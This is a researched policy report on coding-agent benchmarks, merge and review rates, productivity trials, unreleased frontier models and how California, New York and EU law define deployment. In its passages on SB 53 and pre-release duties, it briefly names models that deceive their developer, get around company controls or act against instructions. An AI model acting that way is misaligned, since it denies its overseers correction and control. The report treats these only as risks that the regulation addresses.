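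The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so they evidently disagree with each other or with their own past decisions. METR treated 68% as the best possible score and rescaled the results, so a model scores 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its patches. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged. Before the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, because the models passed the tests on a little over half of the problems on average, while maintainers would have merged a fix for only about a fifth.

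Some of the rejected patches were only untidy, but others failed to solve the reported problem or broke other code in ways the tests had missed. METR's review was lenient in that it told reviewers to overlook the lack of new tests, which projects normally require. But each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually reads the reviewer's comments and tries again, so METR does not interpret the result as a limit on what the models could do. The finding is also dated, because much stronger models have appeared since Sonnet 4.5.

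### Where the benchmark stands in late 2026

SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the best models. R&D World (2026) lists June 2026 scores of 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Mythos 5. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had already advised developers to stop using the benchmark.

OpenAI's reasons cast doubt on the highest scores. It audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and reports that at least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. A model that fixed every bug properly but missed the particular details those tests required might score around 84%. A model could score higher by writing the most conventional fixes, because a flawed test doesn't reject every good solution. But it could also score higher if the answers were in its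 training data, which is the other problem OpenAI identified.

The recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, has longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict and others so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, so nobody can correct the scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

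Newer benchmarks are meant to measure what maintainers care about. Senior SWE-Bench, for example, also assesses whether a solution is well designed. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives both kinds of score from July 2026.

| Model | Solved the task | Solved it with acceptable design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |

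GPT-5.5 leads on the first measure and Fable 5 on the second. When design counted, GPT-5.5 lost 72% of its successes and Fable 5 lost 37%. Both companies have since released stronger models, but a buyer comparing those models still has to choose between the two measures.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

Public repositories (the folders that hold a project's code) record what maintainers did. The main collection, AIDev, began with 456,535 pull requests by five agents, according to *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). It had grown to 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories by the time of *AIDev* (2026).

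Totals of this size prove that many people used the agents, but not that anyone depended on the result. A large share of public repositories are abandoned experiments or belong to one person, who may be accepting their own agent's output. Researchers therefore often study only repositories that many GitHub users have starred. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) required at least 500 stars and found 11,048 pull requests with a final decision. Maintainers had merged 6,774 of them, or 61%.

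Merge rates vary widely by agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates the probability of a merge at 84.3% for Claude, 73.5% for Codex and 43% for Devin. These figures are not a reliable ranking of ability. A Codex user normally sees the finished work privately before deciding whether to open a pull request, so the worst attempts never enter the data. GitHub's own Copilot agent opens a draft pull request at the start and works in public, so all its failures are counted. Users may also give different agents different jobs.

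An agent's merge rate also depends on how a study treats open requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* leaves them out, while *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data* (2026), which covers 71,677 pull requests by six agents, counts them as not merged. Suppose an agent has 60 merged requests, 20 rejected and 20 still open. Its merge rate is 75% by the first rule and 60% by the second.

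A merge is also weak evidence of supervision unless the record shows who checked the work, and studies seem to conflict on how often people do. In the repositories that *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined, 71% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but in 58% of those all the reviewers were AI systems, so people had left a recorded review on only about 30% of the agents' requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found much more human involvement. Among agents' merged pull requests, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which was also the rate for code written by people.

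Both findings could be right. The lower figure for human review includes pull requests that maintainers ignored or rejected, and it leaves out people who read the code without commenting. Agarwal and colleagues looked only at merged work and followed it for longer. Their result, however, depends on how reviewers are classified. In 40% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 22% for human-written code. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

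*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* found that 45% of pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers were merged, compared with 68% of those with comments only from people. This doesn't prove that human review makes code more likely to be merged, because maintainers may not comment on pull requests they never wanted, leaving only the AI's comments.

Company records can also obscure whether a person or an agent approved a change. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial start-up where agents worked through employees' accounts, so the log could name a person as the approver when an agent had approved the change. According to the same paper, Anthropic's review agents comment on nearly every internal pull request but cannot approve one, whereas GitHub's reviewing agent can. An auditor measuring how much work passes without human review has to find out what each account was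 allowed to do.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that the distinction will soon stop mattering, because agents can now meet every goal of code review faster than people can. It would leave human reviewers only high-stakes decisions, such as those about security-critical changes. The argument is strongest for routine work, such as updating a software library to its latest version. It is weaker when the reviewer has to know what the customer wanted, the difficulty companies described in the Chalmers interviews.

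### Whether agents save time

Code that gets merged can take longer to produce with AI than without it. METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

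A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In an update on 24 February 2026, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. At those rates, a task that takes an hour without AI would take the returning developers 49 minutes and the new ones 58, compared with 71 minutes in the first trial. Both confidence intervals from the second trial include the possibility that AI had no effect.

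METR considers the new estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without their agents. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

The bias from withheld tasks could be large. A developer might have eight five-hour tasks that AI shortens by 10%, and two 20-hour tasks that an agent can finish in two hours each. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50%. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10%.

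The recruitment trouble is evidence of deployment, since people who turn down paid work rather than do without a tool have come to depend on it. It isn't evidence that the tool saves them time, because the developers in the first trial also liked working with AI even though it slowed them down.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, until it reached users. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub users, they matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not. After adopting three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, developers made 180% more *commits*, the small saved changes that add up to a program. The number of projects rose by 50% and releases by only 30%. Someone who used to make 100 commits and 10 releases a year would now make 280 and 13, so each release would contain about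 twice as many commits. The number of new apps in four large app stores rose moderately, but total use of apps did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human steps between writing code and releasing it. The comparison is not randomised, so enthusiasts might have become more productive anyway. That would inflate all three figures, though, so it cannot easily explain why the effect shrinks between the commit and the release.

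### Experiments that ran ahead of production

Public repositories contain little software for aircraft controls or hospital systems. In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, instead interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies. They placed each company on a six-level scale according to the most advanced use of AI in its normal production work.

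| Level | Use of AI | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Employees use their own tools | 0 |
| 1 | The company provides assistants | 7 |
| 2 | Agents handle particular tasks within set limits | 4 |
| 3 | Agents delegate parts of a job to each other under human direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents build complete software from a general request | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rewrite software themselves | 0 |

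These researchers define deployment as integration into an active development workflow. By that definition, four of the 12 companies had built or tested something more advanced than what they had deployed. One had evaluated code-review agents but left them out of its workflow. Another, subject to safety regulations, had several agents that together analysed how a product might malfunction, judged how serious each failure would be and wrote a table of requirements. It could not use the system for safety work because its engineers must document the known weaknesses of any tool they rely on, and nobody could do that for agents whose output varied from one run to the next.

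Missing information also held companies back. Agents often lacked access to the internal documents, private programming languages and hardware manuals that human colleagues knew. Confidentiality rules made this worse by forcing some companies to run smaller models on their own machines. Even when an agent had enough information, tests could catch a crash but could not establish that the program did what its designers intended. A person had to judge that, and one of the regulated companies required two people for every code review.

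Integrating coding agents could help within narrow limits. At one company with its own languages and hardware, agents that reviewed code reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. The company's plans to connect the agents end to end were still experimental.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied only twelve companies, too few to represent an industry, and recruited through professional networks where people interested in AI are overrepresented. The sample is therefore more likely to overstate typical adoption than to understate it. Some of the companies behind the research centre also helped pay for the study. The study is useful for the reasons people gave, which can't be learned from a count of pull requests.

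### Four measures of one industry

People who say that coding agents are widely deployed may be counting users, revenue, lines of code or changes that no person reviewed. Two imaginary companies, each with 100 programmers and 1,000 merged changes a month, show how far these measures can diverge.

At Company A, every programmer uses an agent that costs $100 a month. The agents write 90% of the lines, and a colleague reads every change before it is merged. At Company B, only ten programmers use agents, but the agents run day and night and cost $2,000 each. They make 400 changes of 25 lines each, mostly library updates, and Company B merges 300 of them after automatic checks alone. People write the other 600 changes by hand, at 100 lines each.

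| Measure | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers using agents | 100 | 10 |
| Monthly revenue for the seller | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Lines written by AI | 90% | 14% |
| Changes merged without human review | 0% | 30% |

Company A leads on users and lines of code, while Company B leads on revenue and on work that no person checks. An investor would look at the revenue figure in the third column, $20,000, and a regulator worried about unsupervised software would look at the figure for unchecked work, 30%. A survey of programmers would suggest that Company B had hardly deployed its agent.

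Real figures diverge in similar ways. DX, a company that sells tools for measuring programmers' productivity, tracks more than 500 organisations. Reock reports in *State of AI Impact in Engineering* that over 90% of developers there use AI, so a count of users has little room to grow. In one year, median quarterly spending on AI per organisation grew from about $1,500 to nearly $44,000, roughly 29-fold. Over the same year, merged pull requests per engineer, adjusted for complexity, rose by 37%. An estimate based on sellers' revenue would have greatly overstated the growth in finished work.

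AI's share of lines of code can overstate its share of the work, because AI tends to write more lines for the same job. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) reports that the median pull request grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026, a rise of 64%, which is less than the title suggests. If AI used twice as many lines as a person for the same work, it would write two-thirds of the lines when it did half the work, and 90% of the lines when it did 82% of the work.

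### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known forecast about coding agents at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that he predicted AI would be writing 90% of all code in three to six months, which meant by September 2025 at the latest. He added that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" in 12 months, or by March 2026. He did not specify whose code he meant, how to count it, or whether a person could still check it.

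The most favourable reading of the prediction is that it referred to Anthropic itself. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* reports that Amodei told a conference that October that AI was writing about 90% of the code for most of the company's teams, and acknowledged that some people thought the prediction had failed. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, adopted the same reading and still concluded that the claim was probably untrue at the time.

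In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that Claude wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's later count was lower. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Some of that code came from models that only Anthropic's staff could use at the time.

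Anthropic's explanation of the gap is reasonable. Its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include experiments and throwaway scripts, while the count covers only lines merged into production. The count also misses some of Claude's work, and other programs automatically generated part of the remainder. So the share of hand-written code may have been well below 20%. But Anthropic has published no measurement that puts Claude's share at 90% by September 2025. The forecast probably came true at Anthropic some months late.

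Google was further behind. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that AI wrote 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% most recently, and that engineers review all of it.

The forecast was wrong by a wide margin across the industry. Tacho, DX's chief technology officer, put AI's share of merged code at 22% in late 2025. Reock gives 24% for the last quarter of that year, 34% for the first quarter of 2026 and 52.7% for the second. These figures are developers' own estimates of how much code AI generated without major rewriting, and DX treats them as a measure of delegated work rather than lines of code. DX had earlier published 27.4% for the first quarter of 2026, so part of the apparent jump in the spring could come from a change in sample or method. LeadDev's *Why AI isn’t writing most of your code (yet)*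 (2026), based on a separate survey, found in April that most teams used AI for a quarter of their code or less.

None of these sources puts the industry near 90% by September 2025, or near "essentially all" by March 2026, although the share did rise as predicted. If it kept rising by 19 percentage points a quarter, as Reock's last two figures imply, it would reach 90% around the end of 2026, more than a year late. One quarter's growth is a weak basis for that projection, especially since the remaining code may be the hardest to hand over to AI.

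Counting only AI-written changes merged without human review gives the lowest score. Agarwal and colleagues found that 14% of AI-written changes in public projects had no human reviewer. If AI wrote 53% of all changes and the same rate applied, about 7% of all changes would be AI's work from start to finish. This estimate combines two different samples, and the share would be lower at companies that require a review for every change.

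| Reading of the forecast | Around the September 2025 deadline | Latest figure for 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines at Anthropic | About 90% for most teams, by Amodei's account | Over 80% of merged lines; 90% or more with scripts and experiments | Probably true, but late |
| Lines at Google | About 50% | 75% | Missed |
| Code across the industry | 22–24% | 53% | Missed by a wide margin |
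| Changes written by AI and merged without human review | Not measured | Perhaps 7% | Nowhere near |

It would be unfair to count the last row against Amodei, because the forecast was about who writes the code, and Amodei said at the time that programmers would still have to specify what it should do. But many people heard a forecast about programmers' jobs, as they had heard one about radiologists' jobs in Hinton's remark, and the last row matters most for judging that forecast. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024, though the company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck. As long as a person must approve each change, the number of changes a company can release depends on how fast its people can review them.

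## Frontier models that are used but not released

Anthropic's staff write some of its code with models that nobody outside the company can use. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave about 50 chosen organisations access to one of its *frontier models* (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), without offering it to anyone else. Laws differ on whether such a model counts as deployed, and this affects several of the developer's legal duties.

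### Claude Mythos Preview, by invitation

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use the model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and repair security flaws before attackers could exploit them.

The listed price was $25 for every million *tokens* (words or parts of words) that the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in credits, so some participants may have paid nothing. Split equally among 50 organisations, the credits would have bought each 16 billion tokens of output, so a limited release can involve very heavy use.

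Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at attacking software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's view that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. The skill that helps a bank repair its systems would also help a criminal break into them, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start. According to WaveSpeedAI's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*, the company did not plan to make the model generally available, though it hoped customers could eventually use models of the same class safely and at scale.

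Anthropic called the release a "gated research preview", and it was far more restricted than OpenAI's research preview of Codex. By June, the partners' security teams were already using the model routinely, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) described the partners as "deploying the model" to scan their code.

In about two months, those partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or roughly 200 each. This is a large effect for a model with 50 customers, because many more people run the partners' software. But users are protected only after someone repairs a flaw and they install the repair, so the number of repairs would better measure the benefit.

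On 2 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it was inviting about 150 more organisations, which would bring the total to around 200. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the announcements that followed. The company gave a successor, Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners and later apologised because the model had become unavailable. It restored access for a set of American organisations after the US government lifted export controls on the model. Mythos 5.1 also went only to vetted organisations. Unlike Cruise's taxis, which had opened to the public before the company lost its Californian permits, Mythos 5 became unavailable before the public had ever had access.

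A forecaster who asked in March 2026 whether Anthropic would "release" a model of this kind by the summer would have needed to define "release". The answer was yes if it meant that at least one outside organisation used the model for real work, and no if it meant that any programmer could sign up. The same ambiguity affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which was then two months old. Anyone who judged the state of the art by the models on sale would have underestimated it.

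### Weaknesses in cryptography, found during testing

Mythos Preview affected the public through its partners' work. Another discovery led governments to act before the models behind it had any publicly known outside users. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

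Both companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses also do not affect the new American standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

Three days earlier, on 2 December, the NSA, the US intelligence agency responsible for codes, and two other federal bodies had responded with a joint statement. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. An academic cryptographer told Paoletto (2026) that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption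 Threat*).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. The centre kept its timetable, which calls for organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines "aren't optional" (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026).

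These responses were real but measured. Anthropic and OpenAI changed their plans most clearly, moving the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NSA's guidance, aimed mainly at national security systems and their contractors, was to remove several encryption methods. None of these methods were approved for such systems anyway, and the NSA did not say that anyone had broken them. The agencies also had an earlier reason to hurry. President Trump had signed an order in June to speed up the same transition because of quantum computers, so the AI discoveries do not fully explain the new urgency.

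Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December that some experts thought the public reaction had gone too far and saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The companies' statement two days later does not contradict them, because a mathematical weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical. Part of the confusion came from separate research, which Anthropic published on 30 November, about a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind some of the new standards. Whitehouse said that work was "not in the same ballpark".

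A discovery of this kind needs only one success, whereas a taxi that completed one trip in 100 would be useless. If a model finds a particular weakness in one attempt out of 100, a company that makes 500 independent attempts has a 99% chance of finding it at least once, provided its researchers can recognise a correct answer. For discoveries, pass@k is therefore a more relevant measure than the stricter pass^k.

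Once the test succeeded, a thief could steal the result or an employee could leak it, even if the company decided never to release the model.

### How the laws define deployment

The European Union, California and New York use different words for the moment a model reaches other people. The California wording below comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law. New York changed its definition before its law took effect. The original wording comes from New York State Senate records, and the amended wording comes from IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

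| Law | Term | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Making available on the market | Supplying a system or general-purpose model "for distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a business, for money or free |
| EU AI Act | Placing on the market | Doing so for the first time |
| EU AI Act | Putting into service | Supplying a system for its first use in the EU, either to its user or "for own use" |
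| California SB 53 | Deploy | "To make a frontier model available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model |
| New York RAISE Act, original | Deploy | "To use a frontier model" or make it "foreseeably available" to others, with exceptions for training, development and evaluation |
| New York RAISE Act, amended | Deploy | The same as in California |

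The European terms depend on a distinction between a *model*, the trained network, and a *system*, a product built around it, such as a chatbot. Only a system can be put into service. If a German insurer builds a program to assess claims and uses it in its own offices, it has put a system into service without selling anything. A laboratory whose engineers use a model on its own has not put it into service in this sense, although any agent they build around the model could count as a system.

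Article 2 of the EU AI Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. As Anthropic and OpenAI describe it, the search for cryptographic weaknesses looks like testing that the Act excludes.

Recital 97 addresses internal use more directly. A recital explains the purpose of an EU law and guides its interpretation, but does not itself impose duties. This one says that the duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the next sentence says that the most powerful models, those with *systemic risk*, "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training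 took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A leading laboratory probably could not rely on the exemption even without that sentence. If a model writes most of the code in a product that customers pay for, as Claude does at Anthropic, its developer will struggle to argue that the model is not essential to the product.

In California, a developer's own use of a frontier model never counts as deployment, however extensive. The state's vehicle rules are stricter, since a Waymo taxi with a deployment permit counts as deployed even when it drives empty.

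New York's original RAISE Act bill would have gone further than California's SB 53. It would have counted an engineer's use of an unreleased model to write billing software as deployment, but not a colleague's use of the model to improve it. The amended law removed the developer's own use from the definition of deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). In December 2026 the RAISE Act imposed no duties, although the state had opened its registration website in November. SB 53 had been in force since January, and a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

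### What SB 53 requires before deployment

SB 53 excludes internal use from its definition of deployment but still attaches several duties to it. The law covers *frontier developers*, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A company can therefore have duties before its model exists. The heaviest duties fall on *large frontier developers*, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

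A large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must occur in one of several listed ways, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The framework must cover the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. It must also explain how the company reviews its safety measures before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally".

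The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule the company sets. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, but a developer must publish a *transparency report* before or when it deploys a new model. The report describes the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must add a summary of its risk assessments.

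Developers must also report *critical safety incidents* within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These include cases where loss of control of a model causes injury, or where a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The duty applies whether or not the model has been deployed, and the state's reporting form must cover whether the incident involved internal use.

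SB 53 defines neither "internal use" nor "extensively", which weakens its review requirement. A thousand engineers who rely on a model every day are probably using it extensively, while ten researchers trying it out for a week probably aren't. In cases between these, the company decides for itself when the review is due.

SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic and OpenAI to disclose the cryptographic weaknesses. As far as their statement shows, they had not deployed the models, and no injury, loss of control or deception had occurred that would make the discovery a critical safety incident. The discovery might appear in a confidential summary, but only if the company had assessed it as a catastrophic risk and counted testing as internal use. Both companies say they nevertheless reported the discovery promptly to the federal government.

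### One model under three laws

Suppose a developer with revenue above $500 million starts training a model in January 2027, after the RAISE Act takes effect. The training uses more than 10²⁶ calculations. The developer's engineers start using the model in their daily work in March. In June, the developer gives it to 40 partner companies, one of them in Munich, so they can find flaws in their own software. In October, the developer starts selling it to the public.

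| Stage | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: training | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ calculations, or of knowing that the model will, if the developer plans to supply the EU | Framework; incident reports once training passes 10²⁶ | Registration; framework; incident reports once training passes 10²⁶ |
| March: engineers use it | Disputed, because of recital 97 | Confidential summaries of any assessments of internal risk | Framework must cover internal use |
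| June: 40 partners use it | Documentation, a copyright policy, risk assessment and incident reports | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| October: on sale to all | No new duty for an unchanged model | No new duty for an unchanged model | No new duty for an unchanged model |

In the last row, the number of users might rise from a few thousand to many millions in October, but none of the three laws treats this as a new event. The date that matters under each law is in June, when the first outside company gets the model for its own work. A forecaster using the legal meaning of "deploy" would therefore date the model's deployment four months earlier than a customer waiting to buy it would.

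The June date depends on why the partners received the model and where they are. If all 40 received it mainly to test it and report back, the developer would not have deployed it under either American law, and the transparency report would not be due until October. The European duties would usually be delayed too if none of the partners was in the EU, but a single company in Munich would be enough to trigger them, even if it paid nothing.

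Mythos Preview resembles the June stage. Its partners used it to secure their own software, so Anthropic had probably deployed it in California's sense in April 2026, even though the company called it a research preview. Evaluation does not seem to have been the main purpose, although Anthropic could reply that it also wanted to learn from the partners' experience. The question mattered little in practice because Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model without a commercial release, and SB 53 accepts a model card in place of a separate transparency report if it contains the required information.

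The laws differ most on the March row. In California, a state office may learn something about the engineers' use, but the public does not have to be told. In the EU, the outcome depends on how regulators and courts reconcile the two sentences of recital 97. The Act itself also defines a model's *provider* as someone who places it on the market. A laboratory that never intends to supply the EU may therefore not be a provider, in which case the sentence about systemic risk would apply to no one.

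A developer that does plan to sell in Europe would still be unwise to wait until June. The duty to assess systemic risk applies throughout a model's life, which begins with its main training run under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025.

The laws also differ in who receives the information and how soon. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's disclosures to regulators. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that New York's incident reports are also exempt from public records law. An outsider could therefore learn the model's intended uses in June without learning about an accident among the engineers in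 April.

### Triggers in the laboratories' own frameworks

The leading laboratories had written safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. Different events trigger the duties in these frameworks, as the following examples from 2025 and 2026 show.

| Framework | What triggers the duty | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Plans to deploy a model with "High" capability | Put sufficient safeguards in place first |
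| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | "Critical" capability | Have safeguards during development, even without a release |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | Plans for an outside launch of a model at a critical capability level | Review the case that the launch is safe |
| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | Plans for large-scale internal use of a model at a critical level for AI research | Carry out the same kind of review |
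| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, May 2025 | A capability threshold | Protect the model better against theft, whether or not it is on sale |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, February 2026 | Three to six months since the last risk report | Publish another |

OpenAI's two levels correspond to two kinds of danger. A model that could help a criminal is dangerous mainly when criminals can use it, so safeguards can wait until deployment. A model at the Critical level could do enormous harm if someone stole it or if it acted against its developer's wishes, and not releasing it would prevent neither.

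Google DeepMind singles out AI research for a similar reason. A model can speed up the development of its successors once the developer's staff use it, so a review before the public launch could come months too late. Anthropic's newer trigger is the passing of six months, which anyone can check without measuring the model. Its disadvantage is that a powerful model might arrive and do a great deal of work between two reports.

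The companies choose these thresholds, run most of the tests and can rewrite the documents. SB 53 limits that freedom somewhat. A large developer must comply with its published framework and must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. So if a company's framework requires safeguards during development, ignoring that requirement can break state law. The company may still weaken the requirement first, as long as it publicly explains why.

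A capability threshold also works only for abilities that somebody thought to list. A framework might include a threshold for breaking into computer networks, with hundreds of tests for it. Those tests might not measure a model's ability to find new mathematics, which turned out to matter for the security of the same networks.

### Whether duties should begin before release

People who want duties to begin with capability or internal use argue that a model can cause harm before it is released. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, an employee can misuse it, and the model may act against its developer's instructions while it has access to the company's systems. The cryptographic discoveries strengthen the argument, because they gave governments reason to act when the public did not know which companies were involved. In the hypothetical case above, the engineers used the model for three months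 before any partner did and for seven months before it went on sale.

The other side can fairly point out that the cryptographic discoveries ended rather well. Two large companies with close links to Washington found the weaknesses, told the government and kept the methods secret, though the law probably did not require any of this. But this is only one case, and it gives little reassurance about a smaller laboratory or one that would rather sell its discovery.

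A more practical objection is that nobody can say exactly when a model becomes dangerous. The answer depends on which tests its developer runs and how hard the testers try. A developer that must take burdensome precautions after finding a dangerous ability also has a reason not to look for one. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defend testing before release because it gives defenders time to act. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

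This is a good argument against rules that halt research, but a much weaker one against rules that only require a report. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, an American think tank generally sceptical of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A confidential summary every three months costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little and need not delay any experiments.

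Legislators can also avoid rewarding developers for not knowing what their models can do by basing the threshold on training computation, as all three laws do. A developer knows how much computation it has used whether or not it tests the model. But computation is only a rough measure of ability. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with half the computation, the model could fall below the threshold. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but the legislature would still have to pass them.

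Supporters of using release as the trigger say that it gives everyone a clear date and leaves research alone. The date is clear when a product goes on general sale, but much less clear for Mythos Preview, which went to 50 organisations and then to more, under a label that included the word "research". The exception for evaluation adds to the uncertainty, since the developer's lawyers can describe the same partnership as a test or as a service.

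Release triggers also favour companies that use their best models only internally. A laboratory that sold its model would have to publish a transparency report at once, while a rival that used an equally capable model only to build its next one would not. Laboratories need revenue and will probably release most of their models eventually, but Anthropic had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally, and an internal model may do its most important work before it is replaced.

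The case for some duties before release is stronger than the case against, provided they are mainly security and confidential reporting. A public report makes more sense at release, when outsiders need to know what the model is for and how they may use it. SB 53 divides its duties roughly this way. Its main defect is the vague trigger for internal use. Legislators could replace it with something a company can count, such as the first day 100 employees use a model for work other than testing it.

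Even that rule would have missed the cryptographic weaknesses, because the companies found them during tests. To cover such a case, a law would have to require developers to report when they find a serious danger to other people's systems, regardless of how many people have used the model.

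## Forecasts of artificial general intelligence

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that can match people across the whole range of intellectual work, though forecasters disagree about the details. A laboratory could build such a system and keep it for its own staff, as Anthropic has done with some of its models. Whether that counted as the arrival of AGI would depend on whether the definition requires the system to exist, to be available for customers to buy, or to have changed the economy. Published forecasts range from before 2028 to 2116, partly because they differ on this requirement.

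### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

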